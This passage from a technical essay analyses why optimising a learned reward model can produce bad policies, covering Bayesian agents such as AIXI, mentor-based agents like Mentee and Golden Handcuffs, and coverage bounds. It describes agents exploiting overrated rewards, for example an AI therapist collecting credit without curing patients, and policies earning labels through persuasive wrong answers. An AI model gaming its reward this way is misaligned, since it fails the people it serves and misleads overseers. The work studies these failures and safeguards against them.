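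The model that underrates $b$ has a mean error of $0.099\times 0.3\approx 0.03$, thirty times as large, but it does less damage. The trained policy always plays $a$, its learned and true values are both 0.6, and the regret is 0.2. The on-policy condition holds with zero error, yet the policy is slightly worse than the one that produced the data, which earned 0.62. Measured by the learned reward, training appears to be a small improvement, from 0.59 to 0.6. So even perfect on-policy accuracy doesn't guarantee that training improved on its starting point.

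Suppose the developers now measure the true reward of whatever the policy does. The policy that plays $c$ has a predicted reward of 1 but receives 0. Once the developers correct that score, the next round of optimisation picks $b$ and the regret disappears. The policy that plays $a$ has a predicted reward of 0.6 and receives 0.6 every round, so no observation contradicts the reward model and the loss of 0.2 per round continues indefinitely. Running a policy can show that the reward model overestimates that policy, but not that it underestimates an action the policy never takes.

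This contrast holds only if someone measures the true reward and the policy has stopped playing $b$ completely. Training against a frozen reward model involves no such measurement, so even the error on $c$ can go unnoticed. A policy that still played $b$ occasionally would collect evidence that the score was wrong.

The hidden loss can also be the larger one. If $a$ were truly worth 0.1 and the model scored it correctly while giving $b$ only 0.05, the policy would lose 0.7 per round and its developers would still notice nothing wrong. How much that matters depends on what they want from the guarantee. A developer who wants the system to perform no worse than predicted can accept an undiscovered better policy, but someone who wants to prove near-optimal performance can't.

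### A small error that moves the whole policy

The example of the overrated action required a large error, since the model gave its highest score to the worst option. When actions affect which situations come next, a much smaller error can be enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which has reward 0. Each time it chooses to move from there, it has a small probability $\epsilon$ of reaching an instrumental goal, which has reward $-1$. Moving from the instrumental goal leads to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal.

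The designers care about average reward per step. The best policy always moves, and earns

$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}.$$

The worst policy goes to the stepping stone and stays there, earning $-1$ at every step.

When $M=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the best policy earns 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct everywhere except at the stepping stone, where it gives $M/20=5$ instead of $-1$. Under the learned reward, always moving earns 1.03 per step and standing on the stepping stone earns 5. An optimiser therefore picks the worst policy available, and the regret is 1.97.

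A policy that always moves is on the stepping stone in one step out of 102, so the reward model's estimate of its value is off by only 0.06. The estimate for standing still is off by 6. Optimisation replaces a good policy that encounters the error 1% of the time with one that encounters it at every step.

A score of 5 is also more than the failure requires. If the learned reward is correct in the other two states, standing still wins whenever the score of the stepping stone exceeds $\epsilon M/(1+\epsilon)$. With these numbers the threshold is 0.99. An error of about 2 points is enough, in an environment where the terminal goal is worth 100. (The score of $M/20$ works for any large $M$ as long as $\epsilon$ is below 1/19.)

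Marklund and colleagues don't treat this as an arbitrary error. They expect reward models to confuse the reward of a state with its *value*, the further reward that people expect to follow from it. Write $V_*$ for the value of each state under the best policy, and suppose that the learned reward is, up to scale and a constant, a blend:

$$(1-w)\,r+w\,V_*,\qquad 0<w\le 1.$$

Their main theorem is that, for any fixed minimum on the weight $w$, however small, maximising the learned reward produces the worst policy if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. For a minimum of 10%, the constants in their proof require $M$ above 900 and $\epsilon$ below 1/30.

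Such a blend could plausibly arise from the way people compare clips. A person comparing two clips of a game will tend to prefer the one that ends closer to the goal, even if neither earns any points, but the standard fitting method assumes that the preference reflects reward earned within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge by earned plus anticipated reward and each clip shows a single transition, the reward learned from unlimited data equals the value function up to a constant, so more labels of the same kind don't help. Longer clips yield a mixture of reward and value. These results depend on their model of how people choose, and they concede that real learned rewards are unlikely to match the blend exactly.

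They do cite a similar real case. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues attribute this to a learned reward that assigns value to the ladder because of what usually comes after it.

Because these are overestimates, anyone watching the agent would notice them, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that noticing is enough. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose learned reward gives credit for each short period in which a patient resists a compulsion. It could collect that reward forever by never asking for the longer periods that would cure the patient. The provider would presumably spot this and patch it, but the system might then repeat some other intermediate step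 instead. Each repair removes one overestimate, and the system then switches to whichever policy now has the highest learned value. The supremum in Theorem 1 covers all of these policies in advance.

### How often the worst case happens

A reader who accepts every step of this argument could still object that the examples were built to fail. A bound on the worst overestimate for any policy may be of little use for predicting the overestimate that occurs in training.

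Buckman and colleagues concede that their bound won't be tight in every environment, but argue that it will be nearly tight in most real ones, for two reasons. First, there are an enormous number of bad policies, many mediocre ones and only a few good ones. Second, the values of most policies are uncertain, because there are far more possible situations than data points. An algorithm that ignores this uncertainty will overrate some of these policies and choose one of them. A policy chosen because it was overrated is probably bad, since most policies are.

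Their illustration has 1,000 actions with rewards of 0 or 1, where a reward of 1 counts as a success. The first action succeeds 99% of the time, and the dataset contains 10,000 trials of it. The other 999 succeed 1% of the time and have one trial each. About ten of them will have succeeded on that trial, giving them perfect records. The first action will almost certainly have failed at least once in 10,000 trials, so choosing the action with the best record means choosing a bad one nearly every time, despite practically unlimited data on the right one. This failure requires no adversary, only many options and uneven data, and data from a single starting policy are naturally uneven.

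Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, support the objection in one respect. They study the same kind of problem and find that choosing by the raw average, by an optimistic estimate or by a pessimistic one gives the same worst-case regret up to logarithmic factors, so worst-case analysis does little to distinguish these methods. Their results on individual problems, however, favour Buckman and colleagues. Their bound for choosing by the raw average is small only if the data contain many trials of some good action and of every action worse than it. Better actions need no trials, which matches the point that only bad policies have to be ruled out. This requirement is still demanding. If the data contain many trials of five randomly chosen actions out of ten and very few of the rest, the bound guarantees a result as good as the sixth-best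 action only when the five are the worst five, which is one of 252 possible choices.

Bastani and colleagues looked for the effect in a realistic simulation of assigning refugees to cities. They matched the data closely to a published study but arranged the outcomes so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method, which predicts employment and then optimises the predictions, estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for such programmes run from 22% to 75%. So large overestimates can occur without anyone designing the errors. But the simulation is evidence about overestimates, not regret, because when no assignment beats a random one, choosing by inflated predictions loses little or nothing. Bastani and colleagues also report that the team behind the published study responded with new estimates that don't rely on predicted outcomes, and used them to establish real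 gains, so a chosen policy can be overrated and still be an improvement.

In experiments by Buckman and colleagues on a small grid world and four simplified Atari games, the algorithm that uses its estimates without pessimism did well when the data came from varied, exploratory behaviour and poorly when they came from a near-optimal policy. In one game, Freeway, it came close to optimal at intermediate levels of exploration, while the pessimistic algorithm barely improved on imitating the behaviour in the data.

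The counting argument also assumes that each policy has its own independent error. A neural reward model scores similar responses in similar ways, so there are far fewer independent errors than policies. I don't think this settles the matter in the objector's favour, because a model that overrates long answers overrates every policy that writes them, which gives an optimiser many ways to reach the same mistake. Training also starts from a reference policy and moves away from it gradually, so it may stop before it reaches the worst overestimates. How far it gets is an empirical question, since the inequality doesn't determine it.

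## What a Bayesian agent learns about its own policy and about others

As the three-action example showed, running a policy exposes overestimates of that policy but not underestimates of actions it never takes. This is also true of a learner with unlimited computing power that makes exact Bayesian updates on every observation. For such a learner, on-policy accuracy can be proved rather than assumed, which makes it easier to see what else near-optimal behaviour requires.

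### An agent with many candidate environments

At each step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ is everything that happened before step $t$. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. Because these probabilities can depend on the whole history, the agent may never meet the same situation twice, and it may be unable to undo a mistake.

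The agent doesn't know the true environment, $\mu$. It starts with a countable class $\mathcal M$ of candidates, gives each a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$, and predicts with the weighted mixture

$$\xi=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w(\nu)\,\nu .$$

After every step, the agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate assigned to what just happened, then rescaling the weights to sum to one. The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal general learner. Its candidates are, roughly, all environments that a computer program can simulate, with more weight on those with shorter programs. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward under the mixture. No computer can run it, so it serves as a theoretical limit.

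The value of a policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is its expected future reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_\nu^\pi\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}r_k\;\Big|\;h_{<t}\Big].$$

A policy here is a function of the whole history, so an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns still follows a single policy. The agent's estimate of its policy's value is $V_\xi^\pi$, and the true value is $V_\mu^\pi$. These correspond to $\hat J$ and $J$, except that this agent sees the true reward at every step.

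### On-policy value convergence

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the two values converge. If $\mu$ is one of the candidates and the agent follows $\pi$, then with probability 1

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty .$$

The proof has three steps. Write $\xi^\pi$ and $\mu^\pi$ for the probabilities that the mixture and the true environment give to entire histories when the agent follows $\pi$. The mixture contains $\mu$ with weight $w(\mu)$, so for every event $A$

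$$\xi^\pi(A)\ge w(\mu)\,\mu^\pi(A).$$

The agent therefore never rules out anything that can really happen. Under this condition, a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins shows that the agent's predictions *merge* with the truth. This means that, given the history so far, the largest difference between the probabilities that $\xi^\pi$ and $\mu^\pi$ assign to any future event shrinks to zero. A value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the values under $\xi^\pi$ and $\mu^\pi$ can't differ by more than that largest difference.

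Leike also bounds the agent's total expected prediction error. Measured as the KL divergence from the true distribution over histories to the predicted one, this error never exceeds $\ln(1/w(\mu))$, however long the history becomes. If the prior assigns the true environment a probability of one in a million, the total is at most 13.8. The bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur, so a few can come very late.

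The merging theorem holds with probability 1 under $\mu^\pi$, so the argument applies only to the history that $\pi$ generates, not to histories another policy would have produced. The argument also requires $\mu$ to be among the candidates. The failure of frozen reward models depends on the opposite premise, that no setting of the parameters reproduces human preferences exactly.

### Why the agent can stay mediocre

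*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of a Bayesian agent that stops exploring. The agent has two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each possible starting step $i=0,1,2,\dots$. The discount factor is 0.9.

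Trying action 1 at step 0 is worthwhile. It pays immediately with probability 1/4, and otherwise the agent can return to action 0, so the expected value is at least $0.25+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875$, compared with 0.5 for never trying. But suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it never pays is now 102/103. Trying once more is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\approx0.455,$$

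which is less than the certain 0.5. Waiting doesn't help, because action 0 gives no information about action 1. So the agent plays action 0 forever. If action 1 in fact starts paying at step 200, the agent loses half a point per step from then on, while its prediction of its own value, 0.5, is exactly right.

The loss can be much worse with an unfortunate prior. Leike constructs one, which he calls a dogmatic prior, from any computable policy $\pi$, such as doing nothing. Each candidate environment gets a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows $\pi$ but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The twins have a total weight of $1-\varepsilon$. Deviating from $\pi$ then has an expected value of at most $\varepsilon$, because only the original environments could give any reward afterward. The agent therefore sticks to $\pi$ for as long as the expected value of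 $\pi$ is above $\varepsilon$. Evidence can't correct this, since an environment and its twin assign the same probability to everything the agent sees while it follows $\pi$. The prior still gives positive weight to every candidate, including the true environment, so the convergence theorem applies and the agent correctly predicts its own poor results.

AIXI has this weakness under any prior. A policy is *asymptotically optimal* for a class of environments if, in each of them, its value approaches the best value available from the agent's current position. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, is asymptotically optimal when the class contains all computable environments. For each such policy, there is an environment in which its value keeps falling short of the best available by about 1/4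 or more.

### What exploration has to accomplish

In terms of the regret decomposition, on-policy convergence removes the error in the value of the policy that runs. The error in the value of the comparator remains. A second work from the same year, Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, defines a quantity that measures this remaining error. Let $\hat V_t$ be the agent's estimate of value at step $t$ and $\pi_\nu^*$ the best policy in environment $\nu$. Exploration potential is

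$$\mathrm{EP}(h_{<t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,\Big|V_\nu^{\pi_\nu^*}(h_{<t})-\hat V_t^{\pi_\nu^*}(h_{<t})\Big| .$$

For each environment that the evidence still allows, it asks how badly the agent misjudges the policy that would be best there. An agent can calculate it without knowing which environment is the true one. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy that looks best to the agent, then

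$$V_\mu^{\pi_\mu^*}-V_\mu^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\big[\hat V_t^{\hat\pi}-V_\mu^{\hat\pi}\big]+\frac{\mathrm{EP}}{w(\mu\mid h_{<t})},$$

with every term evaluated at the current history. If the agent follows $\hat\pi$, the bracket goes to zero by on-policy convergence. Exploration has to take care of the other term. Leike also proves a converse: if a policy is asymptotically optimal across the class, its exploration potential must go to zero. This direction needs the best policy in each environment to be unique in a strong sense, so that no very different policy comes arbitrarily close to it in value.

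This requirement is much weaker than accuracy on all policies. The agent doesn't need to learn about a policy that isn't the best in any environment it still considers possible. Leike gives the example of three slot machines with average payouts of 0.6, 0.5 and −1. An agent that seeks only information keeps playing all three, because each play is equally informative. An agent guided by exploration potential concentrates on the first two, because learning more about the third, which loses money on average, wouldn't change its choice. In simulations with four machines, choosing each play to minimise expected exploration potential earned more than the standard algorithm UCB1 after 10,000 steps, but less than two stronger algorithms. Leike notes that the method generally earns low rewards in environments with more than one situation.

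### Exploration when mistakes are permanent

Cohen and colleagues study asymptotically optimal agents in worlds where, unlike with slot machines, a mistake can do permanent damage. They show that for any event, such as the agent's destruction, with probability 1 either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with any fixed positive probability. They call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated", on the grounds that a capable agent in the real world always has that option.

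The proof shows that an agent that is optimal in every computable environment must try everything. Suppose the agent had carried out some manoeuvre exactly $n$ times and then never again, despite recurring opportunities. Some computable environment matches the real world so far but gives the maximum reward forever once the agent completes the manoeuvre for the $(n+1)$th time. Nothing the agent has seen rules out this environment, and the agent must be optimal there too, so it must try again. The same reasoning applies after every attempt. If each attempt carries at least a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and with unlimited attempts it is zero.

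The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum, because an agent that had found one could stop exploring. Asymptotic optimality forces the agent to take every available risk, even though it is a lenient standard. It compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position, so an agent in an inescapable trap satisfies it.

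### Matching a mentor

Cohen and colleagues therefore lower the standard. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, which could be a person or a trusted program and need not be an expert. At each step, Mentee either takes the action that looks best under its mixture or lets the mentor choose. The probability of deferring depends on how much Mentee expects to learn about the environment and how the mentor acts from watching the mentor for various lengths of time. Because Mentee's prior has finite entropy, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of deferring goes to zero.

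In the long run, Mentee's value is guaranteed to be at least the mentor's. The proof applies the regret decomposition with the mentor's policy as the comparator, which leaves two errors to control. Mentee's error about its own policy vanishes by on-policy convergence. Its error about the mentor's policy vanishes because Mentee keeps deferring until it has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, and by then it predicts the results of the mentor's policy accurately. The proof therefore requires accurate estimates only for these two policies, and Mentee's estimates for all others can be very wrong.

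The theorem requires Mentee's candidates to include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and it requires a discount rate that keeps the agent's planning horizon bounded. Like asymptotic optimality, it compares policies from the position Mentee has reached. Cohen and colleagues point out that only the exploration is safe, so Mentee could still end up in a disaster while doing what looks best. The theorem would then compare it only with a mentor in the same position.

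Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. Reward dispensers, at least five moves from the start, gave one point 75% of the time. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, while deferring to it on only 6.7% of steps. The test favours Mentee because the mentor knew the one thing an agent couldn't safely learn by exploring, though that is also when a mentor would be useful.

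### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) adds a rate of learning and a protection while the agent acts for itself. Its agent also maximises expected reward under a mixture. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior allows rewards as low as $-L$, for some large $L$. An agent that steadily earns good rewards therefore has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it knows, could lose a great deal. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's best expected value falls to $-1$ or below. Mentors also take over at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, for a stretch whose length grows with $\ln t$.

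The capability theorem compares the agent at each step with the best of its mentors, leaving out any that it consults too rarely. Let $\delta_t$ be the amount by which the agent's value falls short of that mentor's, counted as zero when the agent does better. Then

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t^2\Big]=O\big(T^{2/3}\ln T\big).$$

The number of steps with a shortfall above any fixed size therefore grows more slowly than $T$, so the agent matches or beats its best mentor almost all the time. The theorem assumes that the true environment is in the mixture and never gives a negative reward.

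The safety theorem concerns events that a program can recognise from the history up to and including the agent's latest action. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises event $E$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant $C$ such that, if

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the agent's own choices never bring about $E$ before a mentor has done so. The proof turns the trick behind the dogmatic prior to good use. The mixture contains environments that match all experience so far but pay $-L$ forever once $E$ occurs. While $E$ has never occurred, no evidence can count against them. Their combined weight is at least about $2^{-K(E)}$, so with a large enough $L$ they pull the expected value of any action that completes $E$ below the threshold. Here the agent's ignorance about policies it has never run protects it, and nobody has to estimate the value of those policies.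 If an event shows up only in what the agent observes afterwards, the theorem can't prevent it, but a mentor takes over immediately.

This theorem requires the universal prior, which makes the agent impossible to compute, and mentors who never cause the event themselves. It rules out good novelties as well as bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent may be unable to reach a superhuman level of performance that no mentor can reach.

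The time required is also very long. With $\gamma=0.99$, a random takeover at the millionth step lasts about 230 steps and the chance of starting one is 1% per step, so mentors still choose about 70% of the actions. At the trillionth step they choose about 4%. The constants in the capability theorem grow with $L^2$, and the sum can't exceed $T$, so the bound is trivial until $T$ exceeds $L^6$. For an event that takes only 10 bits to describe, this requires more than $10^{18}$ steps, even if $C$ were zero. The agent may do much better than its bound, but the theorem is best read as a proof that the two guarantees are compatible.

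### Optimality without a model of the world

Kim and Lee keep optimality as the goal. Their agent, AIQI, directly predicts its own future reward for each available action, using a Bayesian mixture of predictors instead of candidate environments. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability $\tau$ it takes a random action. They prove that, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, suitable settings ensure with probability 1 that AIQI's value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best value. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, their theorem allows at most one random action per 10,000 steps on average.

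At first sight this contradicts the lesson of the agent that settled for 0.5, because AIQI's predictions also converge only along its own history. The difference comes from the random actions. AIQI always has some chance of taking any sequence of actions, so its own policy includes a little of every other policy, and an error about any of them eventually shows up as an error about itself. In the proof, the error on a hypothetical sequence of $m$ actions is at most the on-policy error multiplied by a factor of the order of

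$$\left(\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\tau}\right)^{m},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. With four actions and the settings above, the factor is 40,000 for each step, and the proof looks almost 400 steps ahead. Because the on-policy error goes to zero, any finite factor is good enough in the limit, but the theorem gives no idea how long this takes.

The main assumption is that the mixture contains the correct predictor of AIQI's own rewards. This is awkward because those rewards depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on the mixture. Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle, a known theoretical device, to show that a suitable mixture exists. They also prove that AIQI can fail when it learns from a history generated by another policy, even where AIXI would succeed, because it then learns the value of taking an action and following that other policy afterwards.

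AIQI does not protect against traps. An agent that acts at random forever will eventually complete any fatal sequence of actions that stays available. It would then count as optimal from inside the trap.

### When the agent never sees the true reward

All these agents observe the reward they are trying to maximise, or at least the theorems count what they observe as the reward. A system that learns from human judgements observes labels. The convergence theorem still applies if labels take the place of rewards, but its conclusion is then about labels. Write $V_{\text{label}}^\pi$ for the expected discounted sum of future labels and $V_{\text{true}}^\pi$ for the corresponding sum of true rewards. The on-policy error splits into two parts:

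$$V_\xi^\pi-V_{\text{true}}^\pi=\big[V_\xi^\pi-V_{\text{label}}^\pi\big]+\big[V_{\text{label}}^\pi-V_{\text{true}}^\pi\big].$$

Experience eliminates the first bracket, which is the error in predicting labels. The second bracket is the labellers' own error, which more labels of the same kind don't reduce. So when the reward is hidden, learning doesn't guarantee even the on-policy accuracy condition.

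Kosoy, in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives an example in which nothing can be learned about the reward at all. There are two hypotheses. Under one, the best policy always takes the first of two actions, and under the other it always takes the second. Whatever the agent does, both hypotheses predict the same observations. Bayes' rule then leaves their relative weights where they started:

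$$\frac{w(\nu_1\mid h_{<t})}{w(\nu_2\mid h_{<t})}=\frac{w(\nu_1)}{w(\nu_2)}\quad\text{for every history }h_{<t}.$$

The example contains no traps, and the agent can explore indefinitely without penalty, but it still never learns which action is right. Suppose the right action is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and the hypotheses start out equally likely. The agent will always expect 1/2 from either action. An agent that knew the truth would earn 1, so the expected regret is 1/2 per step. Redefining the reward as the agent's own expectation of it makes the reward observable and leaves the expected total unchanged. The regret is then zero, but only because the agent used for comparison no longer knows the true reward either. Kosoy concludes that an analysis of regret has to deal with the hidden reward directly.

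Similarly, more labels can't help an agent decide between two accounts of what the labels mean if both fit equally well. For example, if labellers can't tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one, "labels track correctness" and "labels track persuasiveness" predict the same labels.

Kosoy's remedy is to consider only rewards that make some observable difference. For every such reward that varies continuously and respects probabilities, there is an experiment that ends with an unbiased estimate of it. The experiment may be slow or expensive, and it may spoil what it measures. For example, suppose a robot has to put the heavier balls in one bin and the lighter ones in another. It can see which are gold and which are silver but doesn't know which metal is heavier. The robot can't observe its reward during normal work, but it can learn which metal is heavier by weighing one ball of each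 kind. Kosoy proves a regret bound for agents that can run such experiments, assuming that the experiments take a bounded time on average and that the environment has no traps. For a piece of software, a month of use might be such an experiment, but a five-minute review isn't.

When rewards are hidden, the guarantee that an agent matches its mentor means only that it earns labels at least as good as the mentor's. An agent can do that by finding actions that labellers overrate and the mentor would never take. The safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs doesn't depend on the labels being right, because it concerns events rather than values. If a short program can recognise the first email to an outside address, the theorem covers that email even if every labeller would have approved of it. The theorem doesn't cover harm that leaves no trace in the agent's history.

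## Coverage: how far accuracy on the training data carries over

Unlike the Bayesian agents above, a frozen reward model is not updated on new evidence as the policy changes. Coverage measures how much the model's average error can grow from its value on the training distribution as the policy moves away from the data. The factor of 40,000 per step in the AIQI proof is one such measure.

### The density ratio and the change of measure

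Suppose that labelled prompts come from a distribution $\rho_{\text{label}}$ and labelled responses from a policy $\mu$, which may be a mixture of several models. A prompt and a response then appear together in the training data with probability $D_{\text{train}}(x,y)=\rho_{\text{label}}(x)\,\mu(y\mid x)$. When policy $\pi$ runs, they appear together with probability $D_\pi(x,y)=\rho(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$. The *density ratio* compares the two:

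$$w_\pi(x,y)=\frac{D_\pi(x,y)}{D_{\text{train}}(x,y)}.$$

A ratio of 10 means the policy produces the pair ten times as often as it appears in the data. In the three-action example, the policy that always plays $c$ has a ratio of 1,000 at $c$ and zero at the other two actions.

Write $e=\hat r-r$ for the reward model's error on a single pair. The density ratio turns the policy's average error into a weighted average over the training distribution:

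$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\sum_{x,y}D_\pi\,e=\sum_{x,y}D_{\text{train}}\,w_\pi\,e=\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[w_\pi e].$$

This step works only if the data give positive probability to everything the policy does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

$$\big|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[w_\pi^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[e^2]}.$$

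The second factor is the root mean squared error on the training distribution. The first depends only on the policy and the data. Since $D_\pi$ sums to one, $w_\pi$ has an average of 1 over the training distribution. Its variance there is the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2(D_\pi\|D_{\text{train}})=\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[w_\pi^2]-1$. Substituting this gives the reward shift bound of Tang and colleagues:

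$$\big|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\le C(\pi)\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[e^2]},\qquad C(\pi)=\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi\|D_{\text{train}})}.$$

$C(\pi)$ is the coverage coefficient. It equals 1 when the policy reproduces the training distribution and grows as the two separate.

For the policy that always plays $c$, the mean of $w_\pi^2$ is $0.001\times1000^2=1000$, so the coefficient is 31.6. The reward model that overrates $c$ by 1 has a mean squared error of 0.001, whose square root is 0.0316. The product is 1, which equals the error in that policy's value. Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality because the error and the density ratio are both zero everywhere except at $c$. The bound is loose when the errors are on actions the policy doesn't play. For the policy that always plays $a$, the bound is 0.033, while the actual error is zero.

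The regret decomposition contains two such errors. If training finds the policy with the highest learned value,

$$\mathrm{Regret}\le\big[C(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})+C(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})\big]\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[e^2]}.$$

In the example, the coefficients are 3.2 for the comparator and 31.6 for the policy that runs. This gives a regret bound of 1.1, while the actual regret is 0.8. A guarantee given before training has to use the largest coefficient of any policy in $\Pi$.

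If the reward model is flexible enough to match the true reward, its mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. Getting the same bound for a policy $\pi$ therefore takes $C(\pi)^2$ times as many labels as for a policy that behaves like the data. For the policy that always plays $c$, that is 1,000 times as many. If the model can't match the true reward, the coefficient also multiplies the part of the error that more labels can't remove.

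*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) states a cruder version of the bound for general distributions, using the largest density ratio instead of the average squared ratio, $\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[w_\pi^2]$. The largest ratio is never smaller than the average squared ratio and can be far larger. For example, a policy that plays $c$ 1% of the time and otherwise copies the data has a largest ratio of 10 but an average squared ratio of only 1.08.

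### Ratios over long responses

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the density ratio is the product of the per-token ratios. If a policy makes each token of some response 1.1 times as likely as the data policy does, the ratio is about 156 for a 53-token summary and about $10^{41}$ for a 1,000-token answer.

Jiang and Xie explain how other kinds of problem avoid this growth. For example, suppose a machine has one state and two actions, and the data come from choosing an action by coin flip at every step. A policy that always takes the first action produces a sequence of 20 first actions about a million times as often as it appears in the data. But the machine returns to the same state each time, so it is enough to know what each action does there, and the ratio for a single action is only 2. Methods that use the state in this way need the data to cover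 only states and actions, not whole sequences.

Text does not have this advantage. Two different texts never lead to the same state, so the ratio for a late token's state already contains the product of all the earlier ratios. Covering long responses therefore requires either a policy that stays close to the data or assumptions about how the reward model generalises.

### Prompt shift and policy shift

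The density ratio also splits into a part for prompts and a part for responses:

$$w_\pi(x,y)=\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

Tang and colleagues use this to prove that $C(\pi)\le C_{\text{prompt}}\,C_{\text{pol}}(\pi)$, where $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is the root mean square of the prompt ratio and $C_{\text{pol}}(\pi)$ is the root mean square of the response ratio on the worst prompt.

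Suppose that 10% of the labelled prompts are medical questions, but half of the users' prompts are. Then

$$C_{\text{prompt}}=\sqrt{0.9\Big(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\Big)^2+0.1\Big(\frac{0.5}{0.1}\Big)^2}\approx1.67.$$

Even before training changes the policy, the reward model's error can be 1.67 times as large in use as on the training data.

Developers can reduce prompt shift by labelling the kinds of prompts that users send. Policy shift comes back whenever training changes the policy, but labelling some of the new policy's own responses limits it. If a share $s$ of the labelled responses to every prompt comes from $\pi$, the response ratio can't exceed $1/s$, and $C_{\text{pol}}$ can't exceed $1/\sqrt s$. A share of 1% keeps $C_{\text{pol}}$ at or below 10.

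The product can be much larger than the full coefficient, because a single prompt can determine $C_{\text{pol}}$. For example, a policy might match the data's response distribution on 999 of 1,000 equally common prompts and, on the last, always give a response that has a probability of one in a million in the data. $C_{\text{pol}}$ is then 1,000, while the full coefficient is 31.6. The split is therefore more useful for finding the source of a shift than for calculating its size.

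### Which policies the data must cover

The most demanding condition is coverage of every policy in $\Pi$, which *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines as a bound on the largest coefficient in the class. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that early analyses of learning from fixed data typically relied on this condition, and describes it as too restrictive for large problems. *A Tutorial* (2025) gives the example of Go, where almost every combination of position and move can be reached by some policy, so the data would have to contain almost all of them. The condition is even harder to meet for language. With $10^{249}$ possible summaries, at least one has a probability of $10^{-249}$ or less, and the policy that always writes it has a density ratio of at least $10^{249}$.

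Weaker conditions cover fewer policies. One covers only the policies within some KL divergence of the reference policy, a set known as a KL ball. Another covers the comparator alone. The three-action example shows the order, if the data policy serves as the reference and the ball is just large enough to contain the best policy, which always plays $b$:

| Policies that the data must cover | Largest density ratio | Method with a guarantee |
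|---|---|---|
| All policies | 1,000 | Plain maximisation of the learned reward |
| A KL ball of radius 2.31 | About 430 | Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty |
| The comparator alone | 10.1 | Pessimistic methods |

The ball helps little here because, at that distance from the data, a policy can already play $c$ 43% of the time.

Coverage of the comparator alone isn't enough for plain maximisation. In the example the reward model scores the comparator correctly and the data cover it well, but the optimiser still picks $c$. The method itself has to avoid poorly covered policies. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a guarantee of this kind for a method that penalises chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. With $n$ comparisons, and with a suitable penalty for the comparator in question, the regret is at most of the order of

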